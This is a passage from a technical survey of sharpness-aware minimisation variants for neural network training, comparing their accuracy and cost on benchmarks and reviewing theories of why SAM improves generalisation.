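The two-weight model with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ shows the difference between SAM and ASAM. With $\rho = 0.05$, SAM's perturbation raises the product $ab$ from 1.1 to 1.18 if $a$ and $b$ are equal. If $a = 10$ and $b = 0.11$, it raises the product from 1.1 to 1.60, because almost the whole radius goes to the small weight. ASAM multiplies both weights by $1+\rho/\sqrt2$, so the product rises to 1.18 at both points.

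Fisher SAM measures distance by the effect on the network's predictions. It uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights, and searches the ellipsoid $\delta^\top F\delta \le \rho^2$. The same reasoning as for ASAM gives

$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{F^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}},$$

so weights that barely affect the predictions may move further. The full matrix has as many rows as the network has weights, so any practical version has to approximate it.

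Studies disagree on whether ASAM improves on SAM. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured 80.68% for ASAM and 80.17% for SAM with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, but the two were level on ImageNet. For the same network, *VASSO* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2025) reports 79.91% for ASAM and 80.96% for SAM. The radius probably explains the reversal. Li and colleagues gave ASAM the radius they had tuned for SAM, although a relative change of 0.1 in ASAM is not equivalent to a step of length 0.1 in SAM. *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024) used a radius ten times as large for ASAM as for SAM, and ASAM was slightly ahead (78.91%, compared with 78.62%). Li and colleagues ran Fisher SAM at its own recommended radius, and it reached 80.99%, practically the same as SAM.

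### The quantity minimised

SAM approximately minimises $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$, so the radius also fixes how strongly it penalises the length of the gradient. The gradient-norm penalty separates the two by minimising $L + \lambda\|\nabla L\|$ with its own strength $\lambda$. The gradient of this objective is $g + \lambda Hg/\|g\|$. SAM's two gradients already contain the product with the Hessian, because $g_{\text{pert}} - g \approx \rho Hg/\|g\|$. Substituting this gives

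$$\nabla\big(L + \lambda\|\nabla L\|\big) \approx \left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\rho}\right)g + \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\,g_{\text{pert}}.$$

The method is thus a weighted mixture of the ordinary gradient and SAM's. Setting $\lambda = \rho$ recovers SAM, and a larger $\lambda$ gives SAM's gradient even more weight. The mixture takes no more computation than SAM but has one more setting to tune.

GSAM adds a second target, the surrogate gap $L(w+\hat\delta) - L(w)$. A low loss at the perturbed point does not guarantee that this gap is small. GSAM therefore splits the ordinary gradient into a part parallel to $g_{\text{pert}}$ and a perpendicular part $g_\perp$, and updates

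$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,(g_{\text{pert}} - \beta\,g_\perp).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Moving along $+g_\perp$ raises the loss at $w$ but, to first order, leaves the perturbed loss unchanged, so the gap narrows. Li and colleagues compare published results on DomainBed, a benchmark that tests image classifiers on a kind of image absent from training. GSAM averaged 70.3% over four datasets and SAM 69.5%. GSAM's lead comes entirely from TerraIncognita, where it reached 47.0% and SAM 43.3%. Ordinary training with Adam reached 46.1% there, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. On the other three datasets, GSAM and SAM were within 0.3 points of each other.

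Tahmasebi and colleagues generalise the idea of choosing what to penalise. Their sharpness measures all have the form

$$S(w) = \phi\!\left(\int \psi\!\left(\tfrac12 v^\top H v\right)d\mu(v)\right),$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution over directions $v$, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are functions one can choose. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ may have several components, the formula can express any continuous function of the Hessian, though the most general case needs a number of components that grows with the square of the number of weights. To train on such a measure, one replaces $\tfrac12 v^\top Hv$ with the observed rise in loss along $v$, divided by $\rho^2$, and averages over $n$ sampled directions. Each step then takes $n+1$ gradient computations.

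The first new method from this class, Frob-SAM, penalises the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues. The motivation is a saddle such as $\tfrac12(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$, whose curvatures of 1 and −1 cancel in the trace. The trace is therefore zero, as it is for a flat surface, but the sum of squares is 2. For Gaussian directions, this sum is twice the variance of $\tfrac12 v^\top Hv$, so Frob-SAM in effect penalises how much the rise in loss varies between random directions.

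Det-SAM penalises the determinant of the Hessian, which stays the same under rescaling. At every minimum of the two-weight model, however, the determinant is zero because one eigenvalue is zero. Tahmasebi and colleagues expect their practical approximation to give the product of the nonzero eigenvalues in such cases. In the two-weight model that product is $a^2+b^2$, which changes under rescaling, so the approximation loses the determinant's advantage over the trace.

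In their tests with a ResNet-18 and four random seeds, neither method matched SAM on the full CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Frob-SAM reached 94.96% and 77.16%, against SAM's 95.54% and 78.62%. Frob-SAM beat SAM when 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong (87.57% against 85.42%). It also beat SAM when trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images (74.49% against 72.96%), but plain SGD was at least as good there, with 74.98%.

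### Noise in the direction

SAM perturbs the weights along the gradient of one batch, and this gradient is mostly noise. Li and colleagues measured a ratio of signal to noise between 0.01 and 0.1 while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation that raises the loss on the current batch can lower it on other examples, in which case it is what they call a friendly adversary. Their method, VaSSO, smooths the direction with a running average of past gradients:

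$$d_t = (1-\theta)\,d_{t-1} + \theta\,g_t, \qquad \hat\delta_t = \rho\,\frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|}.$$

The second gradient still comes from the current batch alone. With suitably small learning rates and radii, the error of $d_t$ as an estimate of the full gradient is eventually about $\theta$ times that of a single batch gradient. A smaller $\theta$ smooths more, but the average adjusts more slowly to changes in the weights.

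Friendly SAM uses the same kind of average for the opposite purpose. It treats $d_t$ as an estimate of the full gradient and removes that component from the batch gradient, so that the perturbation mainly consists of batch-specific noise:

$$\hat\delta_t = \rho\,\frac{r_t}{\|r_t\|}, \qquad r_t = g_t - \frac{g_t^\top d_t}{\|d_t\|^2}\,d_t.$$

This choice agrees with the finding that small groups of examples work best and with Luo and colleagues' explanation that SAM penalises disagreement between the gradients of different examples. Li and colleagues object that gradient noise cannot be what makes small groups effective. When they computed the perturbation on a different random batch of the same size, nearly all of SAM's gain over SGD disappeared, although the amount of noise was the same. Adding Gaussian noise to the perturbation also reduced the gain, even after they retuned the radius. Both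 results are also compatible with a benefit from the current batch's own noise, since neither another batch's noise nor Gaussian noise carries information about the current batch's examples. Their translation experiment, in which quality fell as the groups shrank, is stronger evidence that small groups do not always help.

VaSSO was 0.1 to 0.3 points more accurate than SAM on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 to 0.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues tried two values of $\theta$ and reported the better one, which gives VaSSO a slight advantage. The better value was 0.4 for the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet, and 0.9 for the PyramidNet. At 0.9, nine tenths of the weight goes to the current batch, so the method hardly differs from SAM. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found Friendly SAM 0.4 points less accurate than SAM, but Wang and colleagues found it 0.6 points more accurate.

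Perturbing the weights in random directions avoids the need for a first gradient. Trace-SAM, a member of the universal class, averages the loss over such directions. In tests by Tahmasebi and colleagues, it achieved about a third of SAM's improvement over SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a fifth of the labels wrong, it was 1.8 points better than SAM on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points worse on CIFAR-100. SAM's worst-case directions are therefore clearly better than random ones when the labels are clean, but not always when they are noisy.

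### Fixing the rise in loss instead of the radius

With a fixed radius, SAM's perturbation raises the loss by about $\rho\|g\|$, so the rise depends on the current length of the gradient. Wang and colleagues fix the rise and let the radius vary. Their loss-equated SAM (LE-SAM) takes these steps for each batch:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights.
2. Set the radius to $\rho_t = \sigma/\|g\|$, where $\sigma$ is the chosen rise in loss. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
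3. If $\rho_t$ exceeds a maximum, reduce it to that maximum.
4. Move the weights by $\rho_t$ along the gradient, compute a second gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a gradient of length 2 gives a radius of 0.05, and a gradient of length 0.1 gives a radius of 1. LE-SAM caps the radius because the perturbation would otherwise grow without limit near a minimum. It also gradually lowers $\sigma$ to zero during the last epochs.

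Wang and colleagues base their argument for this design on the loss at the perturbed point, which for SAM is roughly $L + \rho\|g\| + \tfrac12\hat\delta^\top H\hat\delta$. They point out that the gradient term dominates for most of training, although flatness concerns curvature. In LE-SAM, the gradient term becomes the constant $\sigma$, so they conclude that it no longer affects the update and only the curvature term remains.

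This conclusion does not match the algorithm. Like SAM, LE-SAM treats the perturbation as fixed when it computes the second gradient. For a fixed $\hat\delta$, the product $\hat\delta^\top\nabla L(w)$ still changes with $w$, and its gradient is $H\hat\delta$. To first order the update therefore follows

$$g + \frac{\sigma}{\|g\|^2}\,Hg = \nabla\big(L + \sigma\log\|\nabla L\|\big).$$

LE-SAM penalises the logarithm of the gradient's length rather than the length itself, which gives small gradients more influence than they have in SAM. Its perturbation corresponds to $q = 2$ in Adly and Le's family, outside the range from 0 to 1 that they analysed. To address SAM's failure to converge, they shrink the perturbation near a minimum, whereas LE-SAM enlarges it until the maximum radius or the falling $\sigma$ limits it.

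LE-SAM may still work better than SAM, whatever the reason. Over three seeds, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from SAM's 80.17% to 81.51% for a ResNet-18, from 83.42% to 84.91% for a WideResNet-28-10 and from 84.46% to 85.91% for a PyramidNet. On CIFAR-10 the gains were only 0.1 to 0.3 points. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 improved from 76.70% to 77.41% and ResNet-101 from 78.54% to 79.31%. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace were also lower with LE-SAM than with SAM in the one network for which Wang and colleagues measured both.

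### Searching for the direction of the highest loss

Chen and Zhou keep SAM's perturbation but change the direction of the final update. Their method, XSAM, explicitly searches for the direction toward the highest nearby loss, which SAM's gradient only approximates.

After the usual uphill step, XSAM has two unit vectors, $v_0$ from the original weights to the perturbed point and $v_1$ along the gradient at that point. Let $\psi$ be the angle between them. The method considers every direction in the plane that contains both:

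$$v(a) = \frac{\sin((1-a)\psi)}{\sin\psi}\,v_0 + \frac{\sin(a\psi)}{\sin\psi}\,v_1.$$

This is $v_0$ turned by the angle $a\psi$ towards $v_1$. After a single uphill step, $a = 0$ gives the ordinary gradient direction and $a = 1$ gives SAM's. XSAM evaluates the loss at a fixed distance from the weights for 20 to 40 values of $a$, between 0 and at most 2 or 4, and picks the value with the highest loss. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction, by the same step length as SAM.

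In the earlier two-weight example, SAM's gradient was 13° from the ordinary gradient, and the point of highest loss was 3° further in the same direction. The search would therefore choose an $a$ of about 1.2, slightly beyond SAM. In a large network, the plane may not contain the highest loss in the neighbourhood, so the search finds only the best direction among those it tests.

Testing each value of $a$ requires a forward pass but no backpropagation. The best value changes slowly, so XSAM repeats the search only once per epoch. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 hours with SAM.

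| Task | SAM | XSAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, one uphill step | 80.93% | 81.27% |
| The same, two uphill steps | 80.91% | 81.44% |
| The same, four uphill steps | 80.65% | 81.37% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 77.04% | 77.22% |
| Small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 | 67.80% | 68.32% |
| Transformer for translation (BLEU score) | 35.30 | 35.63 |

The gains are small but appear in every row. XSAM improves slightly with a second uphill step, while SAM does not, which qualifies the earlier finding that a closer approximation to SAM's objective does not help. Part of the improvement may come from tuning. Chen and Zhou tuned SAM's learning rate, weight penalty and radius before adding XSAM, but XSAM has an additional setting, the distance at which it measures the loss. A version that keeps $a$ fixed for the whole run, which is much like the gradient-norm penalty with a tuned $\lambda$,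 also beat SAM. XSAM did better still, which suggests that updating the direction during training also helps.

### Reducing the computation

Some variants perturb only part of the network. Sparse SAM perturbs half of the weights, chosen by their Fisher information. Tahmasebi and colleagues found it 0.2 points more accurate than SAM on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. SAM-ON perturbs only the weights of the normalisation layers. The accuracy of both methods shows that SAM does not need to perturb every weight. However, perturbing fewer weights can shorten only the first backpropagation, because the second still has to compute a gradient for every weight.

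Skipping the perturbation on some steps saves more computation. If training uses SAM with probability $p$ at each step and the base optimiser otherwise, it averages $1+p$ gradient computations per step. SS-SAM makes this random choice, while AE-SAM uses the length of the gradient to detect sharp regions and perturbs only there. When Li and colleagues combined random skipping with VaSSO, $p = 0.3$ was enough to exceed SAM's accuracy with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using an average of 1.3 gradient computations per step instead of 2.

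Another way is to reuse information from earlier steps. Momentum-SAM perturbs along the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients, so it needs only one new gradient per step. SAF also needs only one, but it has to store the network's past outputs because it estimates sharpness from how they have changed during training. Not every old gradient is suitable. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024), in *SAMPa*, tried perturbing along the previous step's perturbed gradient, which performed worse than SGD.

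Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, take the direction from a running average of the weights, $\bar w$. Their method computes its only gradient at

$$\bar w + \rho\,\frac{w-\bar w}{\|w-\bar w\|},$$

applies it to the current weights $w$, and then moves $\bar w$ slightly towards the new $w$. The final network uses $\bar w$. The perturbation thus starts from the average and points towards the less settled current weights, with no guarantee that the loss rises in that direction.

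EMASAM often matched or beat SAM, but much of its accuracy comes from averaging the weights. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, SGD reached 77.21%, SAM 79.41%, plain weight averaging 81.50% and EMASAM 82.34%. Ratchatorn and Tanaka chose EMASAM's radius of 2.0 in this same setting, as the best of nine. The other eight gave about 81.2% to 81.8%, close to plain averaging. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, where they did not retune the radius, EMASAM reached 82.96%, above plain averaging (81.96%) but below SAM (84.05%). SAM used its default radius throughout. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet reached 76.87% with EMASAM, but only 60.58% with a random perturbation of the same radius. This rules out random steps of that length, but shorter ones might have done better.

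Xie and colleagues leave the amount of computation unchanged but run the two gradients at the same time. Ordinary SAM cannot do this, because it needs the first gradient to find the point where it computes the second. SAMPa instead takes its perturbation from an auxiliary point $y_t$ close to the current weights:

$$\tilde w_t = w_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(y_t)}{\|\nabla L(y_t)\|}, \qquad y_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\nabla L(y_t).$$

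Once $\nabla L(y_t)$ is known, both $\tilde w_t$ and $y_{t+1}$ can be computed, so one processor can compute the gradient at $\tilde w_t$ while another computes the gradient at $y_{t+1}$ for the next perturbation. The perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed point still use the same batch. Xie and colleagues prove that, with a fixed radius, this basic version converges on smooth convex losses.

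The basic version of SAMPa averaged 78.91% accuracy over five networks on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.90% for SAM. The recommended version gives the gradient at $y_{t+1}$ a weight of 0.2 in the update and doubles the radius, which raised the average to 79.22%. On ImageNet, the recommended version reached 77.44%, compared with 77.25% for SAM. SAMPa reduces training time, but it requires two processors and saves no energy.

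For large pretrained models, memory is a second obstacle, because SAM has to store a perturbation for every weight it moves. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this easier. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. SAM then perturbs just those thin matrices. Li and colleagues report the following results for fine-tuning on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval):

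| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 59.74% | 33.12% |
| LoRA | 58.21% | 24.75% |
| LoRA with SAM | 59.16% | 26.59% |
| LoRA with VaSSO | 61.81% | 33.74% |

Perturbing LoRA's thin matrices limits SAM's search to weight changes that those matrices can produce. Bi-LoRA (2025) therefore adds a second low-rank correction, used only for the perturbation. Training updates the first correction to lower the loss and the second to raise it. Both updates use the same backpropagation, so the method avoids SAM's second gradient computation.

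The table below lists the main alternatives, with training times for four of them. ESAM perturbs a random subset of the weights and, in its full form, also computes the second gradient on a selected subset of the examples. Selecting examples had not saved any time, and Xie and colleagues tested ESAM without it.

| Method | Gradients per step | Network and dataset | SAM | Method | Time | Measured by |
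|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LE-SAM | 2 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.17% | 81.51% | – | Wang and colleagues |
| XSAM | 2 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.93% | 81.27% | 2.43 hours in total | Chen and Zhou |
| VaSSO | 2 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 85.06% | – | Li and colleagues |
| Frob-SAM | n + 1 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.62% | 77.16% | – | Tahmasebi and colleagues |
| SAMPa | 2, in parallel | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.62% | 10.94 s per epoch | Xie and colleagues |
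| ESAM | 2 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.21% | 15.97 s per epoch | Xie and colleagues |
| SAF | 1 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 93.89% | 10.09 s per epoch | Xie and colleagues |
| SS-SAM | 1.5 on average | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.80% | 79.34% | – | Ratchatorn and Tanaka |
| AE-SAM | 1 or 2 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.80% | 78.71% | – | Ratchatorn and Tanaka |
| Momentum-SAM | 1 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.80% | 78.18% | – | Ratchatorn and Tanaka |
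| EMASAM | 1 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.80% | 79.87% | – | Ratchatorn and Tanaka |

### Seed noise and tuning

Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between random seeds. SAM's accuracy with the ResNet-56 has a margin of error of 0.70 points, so the results on that network don't show whether SAMPa's accuracy differs from that of SAM, ESAM or SAF. Other gains are too large to be due to chance, such as LE-SAM's lead of 1.5 points on the WideResNet, which is over ten times the margins of error in that comparison.

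Tuning is the larger problem. Four of the studies trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 with SGD, with SAM and with their own method:

| Study | SGD | SAM | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 81.55% | 83.42% | 84.91% (LE-SAM) |
| Li and colleagues | 81.71% | 84.88% | 85.06% (VaSSO) |
| Xie and colleagues | 81.56% | 83.37% | 83.90% (SAMPa) |
| Ratchatorn and Tanaka | 81.50% | 84.05% | 82.96% (EMASAM) |

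Across studies, SGD's accuracy varies by only 0.2 points, but SAM's varies by 1.5. Li and colleagues' plain SAM was as accurate as Wang and colleagues' LE-SAM. Li and colleagues used a radius of 0.2 and doubled the weight penalty for SAM, whereas Xie and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 and the same penalty as for SGD. The studies also differ in data augmentation and other details, so the table cannot isolate the cause. It does show that better training settings can improve plain SAM's accuracy by as much as the largest gain from a new variant. These studies do not establish beyond doubt that any variant outperforms well-tuned SAM on clean image data.

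The evidence for VaSSO is better when many training labels are wrong. With 75% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, Li and colleagues measured 75.36% accuracy for SAM. VaSSO reached 77.40% with $\theta = 0.9$, 80.94% with $\theta = 0.4$ and 85.02% with $\theta = 0.2$, each with a margin of about 0.4 points. Accuracy rose steadily with more smoothing (lower $\theta$), so chance is an unlikely explanation, though a different radius might have helped plain SAM here too.

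## Why sharpness-aware minimisation helps, and when it fails

Explanations of SAM's gains fall into two groups. In the first, SAM moves the weights to minima with lower curvature, and these minima have lower test error. In the second, SAM changes which features of the data a network learns, regardless of its effect on curvature. Both concern implicit bias, a training method's tendency to reach some solutions that fit the training data rather than others, even though the loss function does not favour them.

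### Bouncing across a valley

Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022), in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, began with a loss that is quadratic and curves upward in every direction. From almost every random starting point, SAM ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, as it does on Adly and Le's parabola, and the jumps follow the steepest direction. If $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the learning rate $\alpha$ is below $1/(2\lambda)$, the jumps end at a distance of

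$$\frac{\alpha\rho\lambda}{2-\alpha\lambda}$$

on either side. For the earlier two-weight loss $\tfrac12(10w_1^2+w_2^2)$, with $\rho = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.04, this distance is 0.025, so SAM ends up alternating between $(0.025, 0)$ and $(-0.025, 0)$.

This bouncing matters because the curvature of a real valley changes along its length. Let $u$ be the position across a valley and $s$ the position along it, and suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 c(s)u^2$, where $c(s)$ is the curvature across the valley at $s$. Every point with $u = 0$ is a minimum. The slope along the valley is $\tfrac12 c'(s)u^2$, which vanishes on the valley floor, so gradient descent stops wherever it reaches the floor. SAM computes its gradient partway up the side, at a distance of about $\rho$ from the floor if the learning rate is small. The slope along the valley is not zero there, and each step changes $s$ by about

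$$-\frac{\alpha\rho^2}{2}\,c'(s),$$

which moves the weights towards lower curvature. Bartlett and colleagues derive the same behaviour near a minimum of a general smooth loss. Each update consists of a large jump across the valley and a small movement that reduces the largest eigenvalue. The small movement depends on a third derivative of the loss, but SAM obtains it from only two gradients. In Si and Yun's example, SAM moved along a curve of minima to the flattest one for the same reason.

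### Which curvature SAM reduces

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, extended this analysis to losses whose minima form a continuous surface, as the minima of large networks appear to do. They compared SAM with three losses that researchers often treat as interchangeable. For a very small radius, these lead to different minima:

| Training method | Curvature it makes as low as possible |
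|---|---|
| Minimising the highest loss within $\rho$ (SAM's stated objective) | Largest eigenvalue |
| Minimising the loss one step of length $\rho$ along the gradient | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Minimising the average loss over random steps of length $\rho$ | Trace |
| Running SAM with the full training set | Largest eigenvalue |
| Running SAM with one example at a time | Trace |

In the second row, only the curvature in the direction with the smallest non-zero curvature matters. This is because, close to a minimum, a step along the gradient raises the loss least when the gradient points in that direction.

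SAM's update approximates the gradient of this one-step loss, but it reduces the largest eigenvalue instead of the smallest. Wen and colleagues show that each of SAM's two approximations alone leads to a wrong conclusion, but together they lead to the right one. The one-step loss favours minima where only the smallest curvature is low, which may be why SAM performed worse when Foret and colleagues restored the second-order term. However, the theorem concerns perturbations computed from the full training set, while that experiment used batches.

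The combination works because the gradient gradually turns towards the steepest direction. On a quadratic loss, each SAM update multiplies the part of the gradient along a direction of curvature $\lambda_i$ by

$$1-\alpha\lambda_i-\frac{\alpha\rho\lambda_i^2}{\|g\|}.$$

In the two-weight example, once the weights are bouncing, this factor is −1 for the steep direction and 0.94 for the shallow one. The steep part changes sign at every step but keeps its size, while the shallow part shrinks towards zero. SAM's perturbation then points along the steepest direction and is sensitive to the curvature there.

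The proof assumes a very small learning rate, a radius much smaller than the learning rate, and a largest eigenvalue clearly separate from the next one. Common settings violate the condition on the radius. With $\rho = 0.05$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the radius is half the learning rate, and this ratio grows as the learning rate falls during training. With ordinary batches, which lie between the two cases in the table, the gradient also may not align with the steepest direction. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) likewise concludes that SAM reduces the largest eigenvalue under ideal conditions, when the perturbation aligns well with that direction. The paper proposes Eigen-SAM, which periodically estimates the steepest direction and adds to the perturbation the part of that direction perpendicular to the gradient.

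Even if the assumptions held, lower curvature would not fully explain SAM's accuracy. The first theorem guarantees that perturbations computed from the full training set reduce the largest eigenvalue, yet these perturbations bring almost none of SAM's benefit. The theorem for single examples fits the experiments better, since SAM works best when perturbations are computed from small groups of examples. It is also consistent with the gradient-noise penalty derived by Luo and colleagues. Neither theorem concerns test error, and Bartlett and colleagues call the link between wide minima and performance on new data the most important open problem in their analysis.

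### A few epochs at the end of training

If SAM works by moving the weights along a valley, how they got into the valley should not matter much. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, tested this by switching between SGD and SAM during training. They trained a WideResNet-16-8 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 175 epochs and with SAM for the last 25, and its test error nearly matched that of a network trained with SAM for all 200. One to five final epochs of SAM were enough to produce comparable test error and loss. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also dropped to about the level reached by full SAM training. Results were similar for other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

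The opposite order, with SAM for the first 80% of the epochs and SGD for the rest, left a substantial gap to full SAM training in both test error and curvature. The last optimiser therefore largely determines the result, at least on these datasets. Using SAM for only the last 5 of 200 epochs adds about 2.5% to the computation instead of doubling it. Watts and colleagues similarly found that using SAM in the final phase of language-model pretraining kept much of its benefit. Zhou and colleagues found that switching from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 180 of 200 gave about the same robust accuracy as adversarial training throughout.

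To explain why SAM acts so quickly, they examined which minima are stable. Training can stay near a minimum only if small deviations from it do not grow. If the valley is too sharp for the learning rate, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the weights leave. Let $\|H\|_F^2$ be the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues, $b$ the batch size and $\gamma$ a number that describes how closely the gradient noise follows the curvature. A minimum where SGD is stable must satisfy

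$$\|H\|_F^2 \le \frac{b}{\alpha^2\gamma},$$

whereas for SAM the condition is

$$\|H\|_F^2\left(1+\frac{\rho^2\gamma}{b}\|H\|_F^2\right) \le \frac{b}{\alpha^2\gamma}.$$

Earlier experiments showed that SGD tends to end close to its own stability limit. At that limit, the expression in brackets equals $1+\rho^2/\alpha^2$, so the same minimum is unstable for SAM. If the radius equals the learning rate, for example, the largest stable $\|H\|_F^2$ is 38% lower for SAM.

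After the switch from SGD to SAM, the training loss first rises exponentially as the weights leave the sharp minimum. But further up the valley's sides, the loss rises less steeply than a parabola, so the curvature is lower and SAM becomes stable again before the weights leave the valley. The weights then move to a flatter minimum. In the experiments, there was no loss barrier on the straight line from SGD's solution to SAM's, and the curvature fell steadily along it.

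A change within five epochs is faster than drift along the valley floor would suggest. That drift needs on the order of $1/(\alpha\rho^2)$ steps. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.01$ and a radius of $\rho = 0.05$, this is 40,000 steps, or about 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Escape from an unstable minimum fits the faster change better, although the estimate is rough because it leaves out constants that depend on the network.

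The stability analysis has a more serious weakness. To simplify the mathematics, Zhou and colleagues assume that SAM computes the perturbation and the final gradient on independent batches. When Li and colleagues trained SAM this way, it lost nearly all of its gain over SGD. The analysis therefore predicts flatter minima for a version of SAM that barely improves accuracy. It also leaves the perturbation unnormalised, so its $\rho$ is not comparable to the usual radius. Finally, the proof that SAM converges quickly requires a learning rate so small that the expected loss falls from every starting point, so it cannot apply to a minimum that SAM is escaping.

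Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, keep the normalised perturbation and the shared batch. They conclude that a minimum where SAM is stable must satisfy

$$\lambda_{\max} \le \sqrt[3]{\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\alpha^2}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is an upper limit on the average length of the gradient. If $\Gamma$ stays the same, doubling the radius lowers this limit by 21% and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%. But $\Gamma$ may well change with the radius. When SAM bounces across a quadratic valley, the length of the gradient is proportional to $\rho$, and if $\Gamma$ grows in the same way, the radius cancels out of the formula.

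Deng and Pang trained 900 ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks (VGG is an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-100, with five batch sizes, five learning rates and a range of radii. Larger radii generally led to lower curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue. But test accuracy could fall once the radius became too large, even as the curvature continued to decrease, so the flattest networks were not always the most accurate.

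### Learning the signal instead of the noise

*Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that does not rely on curvature. In its model, each example consists of several patches, like an image. One patch contains the signal, a fixed vector $\mu$ multiplied by the label, which is 1 or −1. The other patches contain random noise that differs between examples. A share $p$ of the labels is wrong. A network with one layer of trainable filters can fit the training set by detecting the signal or by memorising each example's noise, but only the signal helps on new examples.

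They prove that SGD learns the signal well enough when

$$n\|\mu\|^4 \ge C\,d\,P^4\sigma^4,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of a patch, $P$ the number of patches, $\sigma$ the noise level and $C$ a constant. The test error then approaches $p$, the lowest possible value. If the left-hand side is too small, the test error stays at least ten percentage points above $p$, although the network still fits the training data. With SAM, the signal strength required hardly depends on the dimension.

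The difference comes from the ReLU, which passes on a gradient only if its input is positive. A filter memorises a noise patch by responding to it more strongly after each update. SAM's perturbation raises the loss by weakening the responses that help the network fit the current batch. With the radius the theorem prescribes, the response to the noise patch becomes negative, so the ReLU blocks the gradient and the update does not strengthen the filter's response to that patch. In high dimensions, the noise vectors are much longer than the signal, so the perturbation mainly affects the responses to noise, and the network continues to learn the signal.

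An analysis based on the Hessian would miss this, because the gradient changes abruptly when a ReLU switches off. The explanation also fits SAM's smaller gains on larger datasets, because SGD's condition depends on $n$ and SGD can learn the signal too when it has enough data. In simulations with 20 training examples and up to 20,000 dimensions, the boundary between low and high test error agreed with the theory.

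In the proof, training starts with SAM, which prevents the network from memorising noise, and finishes with SGD. But Zhou and colleagues found that this order loses most of SAM's benefit on CIFAR, whereas training with SGD and switching to SAM for the last few epochs keeps most of it. By the switch, the network should already have memorised noise, and the theorem does not show that SAM can undo that. Preventing early memorisation may still matter when the signal is weak or many labels are wrong, but it does not explain why late SAM helps on clean images.

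### Holding back the dominant feature

A network may also neglect useful features because an easier one already lets it fit the training data. For example, a network can often guess the species of a bird in a photograph from the background, but this fails when the background changes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that SAM suppresses features the network has already learned well, which gives the network more opportunity to learn the others. In the paper's experiments, SAM improved the quality of learned features on datasets with redundant or misleading features. This effect could help on new kinds of data even if the network did not reach a flatter minimum.

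*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) examines a related effect in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. Each network computes a weighted sum of the input features, where each coefficient $\beta_j$ is the product of one weight per layer. With one layer, SAM ends up with the same classifier as gradient descent, but with two layers it behaves differently, even when the training set contains only one example.

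Suppose that this example has the feature values $\mu_1 < \mu_2$, and that both layers start with the same positive weights $w_j$. Gradient descent increases each weight at a relative rate of $\mu_j$, so the network relies more and more on the larger feature. SAM first shrinks each weight in proportion to its feature and then computes the gradient. Apart from a factor common to both features, the relative growth rate becomes

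$$\mu_j\left(1-\frac{\rho\mu_j}{N}\right), \qquad N = \sqrt{2\,(\mu_1^2w_1^2+\mu_2^2w_2^2)}.$$

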